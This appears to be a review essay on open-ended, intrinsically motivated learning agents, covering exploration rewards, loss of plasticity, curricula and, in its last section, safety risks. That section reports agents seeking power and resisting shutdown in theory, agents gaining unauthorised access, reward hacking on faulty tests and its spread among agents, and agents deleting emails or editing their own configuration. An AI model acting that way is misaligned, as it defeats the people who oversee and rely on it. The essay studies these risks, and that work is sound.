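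Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, applied this method to a real humanoid robot. The robot copied dances and got up after being pulled to the floor. It also walked backwards with its arms raised when the researchers added a reward for walking backwards to one for raising its arms. Making the model robust enough for a real robot reduced its performance. In simulation, it did 26% worse on reward tasks than an idealised version, but only 2.5% worse at copying movements. Li and colleagues also wrote penalties for unsafe movements, such as pushing a joint to its limit.

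No comparable collection of recordings exists for four-legged robots. In *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues (2026) found that without recordings, an agent that picked policy labels at random soon collected experience with little variety and learned to drag its feet. They had the agent aim for states it had rarely reached, a form of intrinsic motivation, and added a hand-written preference for natural movement. The resulting policies followed joystick commands on a real robot without further training.

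Hu and colleagues also chose by hand what kind of variety the agent would seek. It sought variety in speed before being tested on speed, and in body angle before being tested on body angle. On small angles, it did worse than agents that explored less ambitiously, probably because it had focused on extreme ones.

Newer methods simplify the approach. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) reports competitive results when an agent learns features only by predicting its next state and a rule keeps those features distinct. *ABI* (2026) drops the separate policy for each label and uses what it has learned to choose among actions proposed by existing policies.

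### How people explore

People are a useful comparison because they explore new games without anyone training them first. *What can AI Learn from Human Exploration?*, a 2023 workshop paper, notes that trained agents are far less efficient than people in complex environments. Du, Kosoy and colleagues recorded what children said while playing. In a preliminary analysis, the children's spoken goals correlated strongly with empowerment, which suggests that setting goals helps people explore.

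*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) compares adults, children and agents in Crafter more fully. People who made more progress tended to see a greater variety of states and have more empowerment, a measure of control. For both people and agents, variety rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. Variety might therefore be a better guide at the start, and empowerment later.

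The correlation doesn't prove that people seek empowerment. In Crafter, a player with a pickaxe can do more than a player without one, so anyone who makes progress gains control, whatever their motive. The correlation is also consistent with the poor results of control-seeking agents in Craftax, because empowerment can be a good measure of progress and still be too hard for an agent to estimate from images while it learns.

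People's greater efficiency may also come from what they already know, for example that trees supply wood, and not only from their motivation.

### Short runs in unchanging worlds

The tests are short. The longest exploration in Keller and colleagues' study was 5 million steps, which would take about 28 hours at the real humanoid's rate of 50 decisions a second. A reward that is still useful after a day may no longer be useful after a year.

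The worlds also stay almost the same between exploration and test. Rajeswar and colleagues could reuse their world model because the rules of the simulation hadn't changed. Li and colleagues attached a 4-kilogram weight to their humanoid's body, a much smaller change than moving a robot to a new house. With its original label for standing on one leg, the humanoid lost its balance and hit something within 5 seconds. After the researchers searched for a better label, it balanced for more than 15 seconds without any change to its networks.

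Researchers choose the tasks, so the results can miss some of what an agent has learned. For example, a test of walking and running wouldn't measure what a robot had learned about how plumbing behaves. URLB also starts each task from the same saved copy of the agent, so it can't detect whether learning one task makes the agent worse at another.

Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agent-centric learning* that intrinsic rewards are tied to the environment in which the agent earns them. In their example, an agent in a Minecraft-like world maximises its control by building a wooden fortress suited to a forest, which doesn't help if it moves to a desert. They propose rewarding an agent for how many different, predictable ways it can rework its own knowledge, such as its building techniques. They illustrate this with an agent that learns melodies and combines a program for repeating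 notes with one for playing chords note by note. They report no experiment, and testing the proposal would require moving an agent through a series of different worlds.

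## Can such an agent keep learning for a lifetime?

A robot that makes 50 decisions a second around the clock would make nearly 16 billion in ten years, about 3,000 times as many as in Keller and colleagues' longest exploration. The robot could stop learning in that time because its reward no longer leads it to anything new, because its network can no longer learn, or because there is nothing left to learn in the house.

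### Rewards that fade and rewards that stick

A reward for novelty or surprise can almost disappear, as it did for the Mario agent on the third level. Even before then, fading rewards can keep a robot from returning to places it has only begun to explore. Suppose it has seen half of the cellar when something in the attic draws it upstairs. The cellar stairs and the near half of the cellar are no longer new to it, so nothing along the way rewards it for going back, and it may never see the rest. Researchers call this *detachment*. A robot can avoid it by keeping a list of promising places and returning to one before exploring further, as long as it can still get there.

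Rewards for control have the opposite problem, because they can stay high forever, as with the hundred-setting switch. Belikov calls this "camping on a toy" and also describes a social version. One agent sends random symbols from an alphabet of 16, and another gives a different fixed reply to each symbol. The sender's choice determines the reply, so the sender has 4 bits of control per message, even though the messages mean nothing.

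Rescaling rewards can hide a decline in exploration. Suppose three runs earn novelty scores of 10, 20 and 30, and the algorithm rescales each batch to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the runs later become almost identical and score 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, rescaling produces the same three numbers. The agent still gets a strong reward for its best run, however little that run explored.

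Belikov's proposed experiment with scarce energy would put agents in a world of predators and prey. At each step, an agent's energy e changes to

e′ = e − cost of the action + food,

within fixed limits. The movement it actually makes is

a′ = m(e) · a + σ(e) · ε,

where a is the movement it chose and ε is random noise. As energy falls, the strength m falls and the noise level σ rises. With Belikov's suggested formulas and a maximum energy of 1, an agent with full energy moves exactly as it chose. At half energy, it moves half as far and makes random errors with a typical size of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. Food earns no reward, so the agent's only reason to eat would be to keep control.

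Scarce energy might only replace a short routine with a longer one. Belikov expects agents to repeat a cycle of foraging, playing and returning to base, which an agent could do for years without learning anything. Prey that learn to escape would do more to keep a predator learning, because its old methods would stop working. But other agents can also be predictable, or divide the toys among themselves. The proposed experiments would therefore compare stationary food with prey that try to escape, in worlds that also contain a controllable toy or a noisy television.

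### Losing the ability to learn

Even with a good reward, a robot's network can fail in two ways. In *catastrophic forgetting*, training on something new overwrites what the network learned earlier, so a robot that learns to iron may forget how to stack plates. In *loss of plasticity*, the network gradually gets worse at learning anything new.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) measured loss of plasticity by training a network on a long series of image tasks. In each task, the network used 1,200 examples to learn to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks didn't get harder, so falling scores would mean the network was getting worse at learning. On early tasks, it classified up to 88% of new images correctly. By the 2,000th task, it did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers,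 and with some settings it did worse.

In another test, a network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object, five at a time, and kept practising the old ones. Its earlier training helped at first, but by the end its accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network trained from scratch on all 100.

The most worrying result for a long-lived robot came from a simulated four-legged "ant" rewarded for moving forward efficiently in a world that never changed. Trained with the standard algorithm PPO, the ant improved for about 3 million steps, but then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. At 50 decisions a second, a robot would reach its best performance after about 17 hours and fail completely within five days. Reinforcement learning can fail this way even in a constant world because an agent's behaviour affects what it experiences, so the data its network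 learns from keeps changing.

Most units in the failing ant's network had become *dormant* (almost never active), and its weights had grown. L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, often helped, but in the ant's network it made the weights too small for the agent to commit to good behaviour. Several popular training techniques, including the Adam optimiser and dropout, made the loss of plasticity worse.

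### How continual backpropagation works

*Backpropagation* is the standard method for calculating how to adjust a network's weights. A new network starts with small random weights, so its units respond in varied ways, but much of this variety disappears during training. Dohare and colleagues' *continual backpropagation* restores some of it by adding these steps to each ordinary update:

1. The algorithm updates a score for each hidden unit,

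u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|,

where h is the unit's output and the w are the weights of its outgoing connections. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 currently contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

2. It counts the units that have existed for more than a set number of updates, such as 1,000.
3. It adds a tiny fraction of this count to a running total. With 512 units and a fraction of 0.00001, the total reaches 1 after about 200 updates.
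4. When the total passes 1, the algorithm picks the eligible unit with the lowest score. It gives this unit new random incoming weights, sets its outgoing weights to 0, and subtracts 1 from the total.

The new unit's outgoing weights are 0, so it doesn't affect the network's output until training changes them. Its score also starts at 0, so the age limit protects it from immediate replacement.

Continual backpropagation did best in the series of image tasks and prevented any loss of plasticity in the test with 100 kinds of object. It also kept the ant improving for all 50 million steps when combined with a slight penalty on large weights. Without that penalty, the ant's performance depended heavily on the exact settings.

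In the Sequoia Capital podcast, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind this algorithm. The experiments don't show that, because they weren't designed to test forgetting. In the test with 100 kinds of object, the network kept practising the old ones, and in the series of pairs, Dohare and colleagues measured how well it learned each new task. The score in step 1 could even cause forgetting. A contribution from 100 updates ago counts about 37% as much as the latest one, so units that a robot needs only for decorating a Christmas tree could look useless by June.

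### Larger networks and gradual change

Larger networks keep their plasticity for longer, but not indefinitely. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded the copy. The larger models got better at learning Vietnamese at first, but eventually all the models got worse. The decline began after about

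T = 0.000013 × P^0.827

language tasks, where P is the number of parameters. A model with ten times as many parameters therefore lasts only about 6.7 times as long. The formula predicts that a model with a billion parameters will start to decline after 1.8 trillion tokens. That is an extrapolation, though it fits earlier research on models of that size.

The decline was slow and small, unlike the ant's collapse. Differences between languages could hide it, so the researchers had to choose carefully when to test. They couldn't identify the cause. In one of the models that declined earliest and most, the share of dormant units stopped growing after the fifth cycle, so replacing dormant units might not be enough.

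Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, argue that standard tests exaggerate the loss of plasticity by switching abruptly between tasks. When they made the changes gradual, for example by slowly increasing the share of examples from the new task, the loss became much milder. Their explanation is that a small change moves the best weights only slightly, so training can follow them, while a sudden change can leave the network stuck with a poor solution.

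A family's habits mostly change gradually, but moving house is sudden. A robot could make the change more gradual by practising on a mixture of recordings from both houses. This can't be a complete solution, because the ant collapsed on a floor that never changed, and Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that three of their models also lost plasticity when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages.

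### A world that is always bigger than the agent

Javed and Sutton's *big world hypothesis* holds that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, according to the Alberta research institute Amii's (2023) account of a seminar by Javed. The agent can't represent the best policy, so it has to use approximations and keep revising them. This implies that a household robot would always need plasticity, because it could never learn everything about its house. With its limited capacity, it might learn about the garden in spring at the expense of details about the heating, and then relearn those details in autumn.

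More computing power may not solve this, because it also lets an agent sense the world in more detail. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this as one of Javed and Sutton's reasons for expecting the hypothesis to remain true. It contrasts their view with the *platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that AI models are converging on a shared representation of reality. If they are, enough training in varied simulations could prepare an agent for the real world.

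Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, treat the agent as a program running inside its environment, which guarantees that the environment is larger. They propose an intrinsic reward called *interactivity*. In its practical form, it compares the future errors of two copies of a predictor, one that stops learning now and one that continues:

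r = errors without further learning − errors with further learning.

If the total errors would be 10 and 4, the agent's reward is 6. If the agent stops learning, the two totals are equal and the reward is zero. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if an agent seeking this reward ever stops learning, it does worse than it could have.

They tested it with an agent that observed only its own actions, so it had to act in ways that gave it something new to learn. A deep network with standard nonlinear units soon failed, while a deep linear network succeeded and did better with more layers. But the successful agent only produced a constantly changing wave of actions. Interactivity gave it a reason to keep learning, but didn't ensure that it learned anything useful.

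### Generating new challenges

An agent can have access to endless information and still stop improving. Zhu and Van Roy point out that measuring the exact value of a single action can provide unlimited information, most of it useless for choosing among a few actions. Some agents fail even when the useful information is endless. In their "insatiable" bandit, an agent that considers only a fixed set of items eventually stops improving, while a standard method that considers infinitely many at once can't settle on a choice.

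Several systems therefore try to give an agent challenges at the edge of its ability. One of the best known is POET, from 2019, which generates obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. It keeps a population of courses and agents, makes altered copies of the courses, and discards the copies that are too easy or too hard. It also tests agents on each other's courses, since a skill learned on one may help with another.

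Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, object that POET wastes computation on courses it then throws away, and that people have to choose the thresholds. Their method, PAIRED, uses three learners. A generator builds an environment, and two agents, called the protagonist and the antagonist, try to solve it. The generator's reward is an estimate of the protagonist's *regret*:

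regret = antagonist's return − protagonist's return.

For example, three mazes might give these results:

| Maze | Protagonist | Antagonist | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Goal behind a long wall | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Goal completely walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

PAIRED's generator favours the long wall, which is difficult but solvable. Once the protagonist also scores 0.8 there, the regret is 0 and the generator has to find another layout. A generator rewarded for making the protagonist fail would wall in the goal, and one that placed blocks at random would rarely build a proper maze. Protagonists trained with PAIRED did better than agents trained with either alternative in hand-designed mazes they had never seen.

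The antagonist only approximates the best possible agent. If neither agent can solve a difficult maze, the estimated regret is 0, the same as for a maze with no solution, so the generator gets no reward for building it. Chance can also inflate the estimate, because in practice PAIRED subtracts the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best. If two equally good agents each succeed half the time, with a return of 1 for success, the estimated regret is about 0.5. People still write the reward for reaching the goal and decide what the generator can change.

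In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) generated goals as well as places. Each task in their system, XLand, combines a three-dimensional world, a goal for each player, and a set of other players. Programmers defined relations such as "near", "on", "seeing" and "holding", and the system combined them into goals like holding a purple sphere near a yellow one. An agent received a reward of 1 at each step in which its goal was satisfied.

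Training on a fixed mixture of tasks in XLand didn't work, so Stooke and colleagues changed the mixture as the agents improved. They also trained several generations of agents, each starting by learning from the one before. The final agent earned some reward in every test level that people could solve, and could play Capture the Flag without having practised it. XLand has an enormous number of tasks, but all their goals are combinations of relations that its programmers chose.

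### Choosing tasks by watching the agent

An agent's score may not show that it is close to succeeding. *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) gives an example from the strategy game StarCraft. A team of agents had a win rate of 0%, but in one recording it defeated all but one of its enemies before its play broke down. A regret-based generator might have dropped this task. The paper's method, VIP, kept it, and the win rate rose to about 80%.

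VIP repeats these steps:

1. The agents train on one task for 10 million steps.
2. The system records one of their battles.
3. A model that can interpret video watches the recording, reads the win rate and a list of earlier tasks, and suggests the next task.
4. A program matches the suggestion to the most similar task available.

After 16 tasks, the researchers gave the agents 10 million steps of practice on each of three new maps. The table shows the percentage of battles the agents won.

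| Choice of tasks | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIP | 53 | 84 | 76 |
| VIP without video | 51 | 0 | 21 |
| Random | 49 | 0 | 59 |
| No earlier training | 40 | 4 | 16 |

Watching the agents clearly helped on the second map. The advantage over random tasks on the third map is less certain, because the results of the five runs varied widely. Agents trained from scratch with settings tuned for each map did better than VIP on two of the three maps, but finding those settings took about 100 times as many steps.

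VIP doesn't create tasks. It had 12 training maps with ten difficulty levels each, so it would eventually run out of new tasks. OMNI-EPIC, which writes code for new environments, avoids this limit but needs a simulator it can program. Neither system could give a household robot a new kitchen to practise in, except in simulation.

### The longest runs

Learning was still improving at the end of some long runs, but not all:

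| Run | Length | Learning by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Ant with PPO | 50 million steps | Collapsed |
| Ant with continual backpropagation | 50 million steps | Still improving |
| Image pairs with L2 regularisation | 5,000 tasks | Still improving |
| Language models | Up to 1.9 trillion tokens | Slowly getting worse |
| StarCraft agents with VIP | 160 million steps | Still able to learn new maps |
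| XLand agents | 700,000 games | New behaviour in successive generations |

None of these runs relied on an intrinsic reward. The ant was rewarded for moving forward, the StarCraft agents for winning battles, and the XLand agents for meeting their assigned goals. The other networks learned from labelled images or text. The results show that some learners can keep learning for a long time, but not that curiosity or a desire for control would keep giving them useful things to learn.

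The Claude agents on the simulated island ran for 30 hours without an assigned task, but only with hourly restarts. They learned by writing notes, so they couldn't lose plasticity.

At 50 decisions a second, the ant's 50 million steps would take less than 12 days. XLand comes closer to a lifetime. A game lasts two minutes at normal speed, so playing 700,000 of them once each would take about 2.7 years. But the world started afresh in each game, so an agent never had to deal with the effects of what it had done in earlier ones.

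## What are the risks when no one has set the task?

An owner can usually tell when a robot that earns points for racking plates has gone wrong. If the robot instead earns reward for curiosity or control, nobody has given it a task, so its owner has to work out from the reward what it will try to do. Researchers have already seen agents cheat, obstruct one another and manipulate simulated people. The bigger fear is that agents would take power from people and keep it, but the support for this comes mostly from theorems and arguments.

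### Control and power

A robot that is off has an empowerment of 0 bits, because it can't affect anything. An agent that maximises its empowerment over a long enough horizon therefore has a direct reason to stay on. So does a curious agent, because it sees nothing new while it is off. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that in many environments most other rewards also favour staying on.

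Suppose a robot must either switch off for good or stay on and settle in one of three rooms. Each of these four outcomes has its own reward per step, and the robot maximizes its average reward over an endless future. If the rewards are drawn at random, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is the best choice three times in four. With 99 rooms, it is the best choice 99 times in 100. The general proof relies on symmetry. If switching off is the best choice under some set of rewards, swapping the rewards for "off" and one of the rooms makes staying on the best choice.

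The theorem applies to agents that behave optimally in a finite world they can fully observe. "Most" refers to all possible rewards, whereas designers try to write good ones. The result about switching off also assumes that the agent gives the distant future about as much weight as the present, which is how a lifetime learner is supposed to plan. Turner and colleagues caution that they haven't proved that superintelligent agents will seek power, and that they don't know when doing so would take power away from others. They define power as how well an agent could do, on average, across many possible goals, which is different from empowerment.

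*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to agents that learn and make mistakes, provided changing their settings can direct them toward many different goals. But *The Veto Variable* (2026) calls it an open question whether today's leading AI systems treat shutdown as undesirable, and notes Turner's argument that trained policies don't optimise reward.

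The direct evidence on intrinsic rewards comes from small simulations. Mohamed and Rezende's empowered agent ran from a predator, and in Shah and colleagues' experiment a strong pendulum held a weaker one back. Neither simulation included people or an off switch.

Stronger evidence of power-seeking comes from agents that did have a task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote METR's investigation, said in a September interview that the agents had worked hard to get better internet access because it might be useful to the group. So assigning a task doesn't stop agents from seeking general-purpose resources.

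### Rewarding other people's options

Designers could instead reward an agent for giving people more control. Yuqing Du and colleagues proposed this in *Assistance via Empowerment* in 2020, and Vivek Myers and colleagues developed it in 2024. A robot rewarded this way wouldn't need to know what its owner wanted. It could clear boxes from the hall because that would let the owner reach more places.

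*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) shows that helping one person this way can harm another. They put a user, a bystander and an assistant on a 5-by-5 grid with walls and movable boxes. One assistant earned reward for increasing the user's empowerment over the next three steps, and another for helping the user reach the goal it inferred from the user's movements. The table shows the percentage of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

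| What the assistant could do | Reward for user's empowerment | Reward for user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43 | 49 |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56 | 61 |
| Move any box | 31 | 58 |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27 | 96 |

When the goal-inferring assistant could freeze the bystander, it repeatedly stopped the bystander from moving near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The empowerment assistant already expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less reason to freeze it. Assistants also caused harm by doing nothing. In one layout, the assistant left the bystander trapped in a corner where the user never needed to go, while a random assistant might have freed it by luck.

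In a preliminary test, the researchers rewarded the assistant for both the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The original assistant had reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 layouts. The new reward raised it in 52% of those layouts and had no significant effect in the rest. However, the user reached fewer goals, and somebody has to decide how much each person's empowerment counts.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, offer a rule for that decision. They object that empowerment measures the effects of actions without asking whether people can reach their goals. Their measure of one person's power is

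I = log₂ Σ C²,

where C is the person's chance of reaching a particular goal, reduced for delay, and the sum covers every goal the person might have. Someone who can reach any of four goals at once and with certainty has 2 bits of power. If each attempt works only half the time, that falls to 0.

To combine people, the simplest version of their formula is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−I),

summed over everyone affected. Two people with 2 bits each give a total of 1. If one has 4 bits and the other 0, the total is about −0.09, and it would stay below 0 however powerful the first person became. The robot therefore gains most by helping whoever has least power.

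Heitzig and Potham expect such a robot to accept correction, follow social norms and avoid irreversible changes. They derive this from theory and leave experiments to a companion paper. The robot would need a good model of how people pursue their goals. Because the measure covers every possible goal, a child's access to the knife drawer would count as power unless the robot predicted that an injury would later take away more options than the access gave.

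### Rewards with no term for harm

The formulas for curiosity include no penalty for damage. A robot that had never seen a curtain near a gas flame would expect to learn something from putting one there. In Montezuma's Revenge, Burda and colleagues' curious agent often jumped back and forth over a deadly skull. Games limit the harm from such behaviour because the player can start again. The risk to people is inferred from the formula, but the inference is simple, since no part of the reward would discourage the robot from putting the curtain near the flame.

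A reward for influence has a similar gap, because an agent could earn as much by lying to people or frightening them as by helping them. In the influence experiments, a listener could learn to ignore unhelpful messages, but a person dealing with a persuasive machine may not notice that its messages are unhelpful. Wan and colleagues' teacher manipulated simulated students even though it was rewarded for certainty, not influence.

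An agent that learns its reward from people could learn to avoid harm, but only if their feedback covers it. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent had a faulty model of approval and got stuck in a loop. This did no harm on a grid, but a robot with a similar fault might keep repeating a dangerous action.

### Can feedback repair the reward?

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton accept that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer opportunities to intervene. But they argue that people can often correct a faulty reward as they go, because the way the reward combines measurements such as step count is adjusted according to the user's satisfaction. In their example, if an agent started making too many paperclips, its reward would change in response to people's concern before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people revise the goals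 they set for one another, and add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) replies that this gives the agent more things to exploit. An agent rewarded for step count could attach the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. If the reward also depends on the user's satisfaction, the agent could pressure the user into reporting it. Adjusting the weights on a hundred measurements wouldn't help if every combination led a capable agent to do something dangerous.

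Byrnes also points out that an agent plans using its own learned estimate of what is good, which can differ from the reward. Many people avoid an addictive drug even though taking it would feel good, and some people with alcoholism take medicine to help them avoid drinking. Similarly, an agent might try to prevent a change to its reward because the change conflicts with what it values now.

The two sides agree on more than this suggests. If a fitness agent shook the tracker today, its owner would notice and complain, and the agent would be given a better reward. Byrnes calls this cycle of training, watching, switching off and changing something "the usual agent debugging loop", and expects it to keep working until agents can anticipate and plan around their programmers' interventions. Silver and Sutton's paperclip example depends on people being able to see the problem and on the agent not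 tampering with the signs of their distress. They don't explain why a highly capable agent would leave those signs alone.

Wan and colleagues' teacher changed the signal that was supposed to reveal the student's preference, which supports Byrnes on this point. But Byrnes hasn't proved that every combination of measurements is dangerous. The examples assume an agent that pursues a crude measure to an extreme and is powerful enough to do so without being stopped. Byrnes thinks a safe reward probably exists but that nobody has found it. Neither side tests its claim in an experiment, so the proposal remains unproven as a way to control an agent that can hide its mistakes, though it is a reasonable way to correct visible ones.

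Byrnes treats current language models as a separate case because most of their behaviour comes from imitating human writing. In a later essay, *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes predicts that such failures will return in agents trained mainly by reward, since programmers write rewards in code instead of natural language. That reason applies less to methods like ELLM and Motif, which turn a language model's judgements into rewards, although those judgements can also be wrong.

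In the comments on the original post, one reader suggested that developers would have to solve most reward hacking anyway to build very capable systems. Byrnes replied that ordinary training could teach models not to lie and cheat flagrantly, and expected the large companies to fix that behavior soon. By November 2026, some companies had fixed it much better than others.

### Cheating that spreads

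That month, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reported 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty, so correct code failed it. The agent could submit honest code, report the fault, or break its instructions by writing code designed to pass the faulty test.

When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Even when the record was empty, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 that hadn't read this.

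Catching the cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But when the record already listed the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning.

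The habit of cheating could carry over to another problem. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, but every agent followed the rules on the second problem.

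These agents read one another's work but their weights stayed fixed, so the experiments show faults spreading through shared information, not a lasting change in values. Ndousse and colleagues' novices learned useful habits by watching experts, and an agent could learn bad habits the same way. If an agent also trained on what it saw, the fault might outlast the conversation, but Vaid didn't test that.

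Cheating doesn't always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so which models cheat more may depend on the situation.

### Are hand-written rewards any safer?

Vaid's agents cheated on a test that someone had written for a particular task. Hand-written rewards have often failed in the same way. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent collected points by going in circles instead of following the course. The care robot that pressed too hard on a patient's arm also scored well on its task's reward. Returning to one reward per task would therefore bring this problem back.

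General rewards can make that problem worse by giving agents more skills. This is probably why Motif's agent found the loophole in the oracle task, while agents trained only on the task reward did not.

People can also use a task to check an agent's behaviour. The designer of the boat race could see that the boat wasn't racing and add waypoints to the reward. If a curious robot spends a week taking the boiler apart, its reward may be working as written. The owner can object, but only after noticing what the robot is doing, and may have no earlier description of good behaviour to compare that with.

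### Limits on exploration

A safety test is less informative when the agent keeps changing. In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) define an open-ended system as one whose products are new and learnable to an observer. If the observer stops learning today, some later products will always be harder to predict than earlier ones. They conclude that a check made today can't guarantee safety later. Their definition also implies that an observer who keeps watching will predict better, so it supports continual testing more than giving up on prediction.

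Some of their examples have already happened, although to agents with assigned tasks. An OpenClaw software agent reportedly began deleting a user's emails after condensing its memory, which removed an instruction to ask first. The user couldn't stop it remotely. Another OpenClaw agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, which nobody noticed for two weeks.

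Sheth and colleagues recommend several kinds of protection:

- Simple monitors check everything the agent does and pass worrying cases to people or more capable systems.
- The agent explores only close to behaviour already known to be safe, and changes by a limited amount at a time.
- Some rules always apply, however much the agent's goals change.
- Developers update the agent's training in human values and attack the whole system repeatedly to find weaknesses, instead of testing it once.

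They argue that designers can't maximise speed, novelty and safety together. They would allow freer exploration in art or games than in medicine or robotics. This is a position paper, so it doesn't test how well these measures work. Even advocates of open-ended systems accept much of the concern. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) treats solving the safety problems as a minimum requirement for any system worth building.

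Some researchers hope that groups of agents will regulate themselves. Vaid's honest agents reduced cheating by posting warnings, but in the 256-agent networks 12% still cheated after three rounds, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent.

A contained world limits the damage when such measures fail. Cloos and colleagues cut their island agents off from the internet, the simulator's source code and one another. An agent could throw a ring into the ocean or believe something false for 30 hours without harming anyone. A household robot could explore a simulated kitchen just as safely, but it would have to work in the family's real kitchen to learn where they keep their plates.
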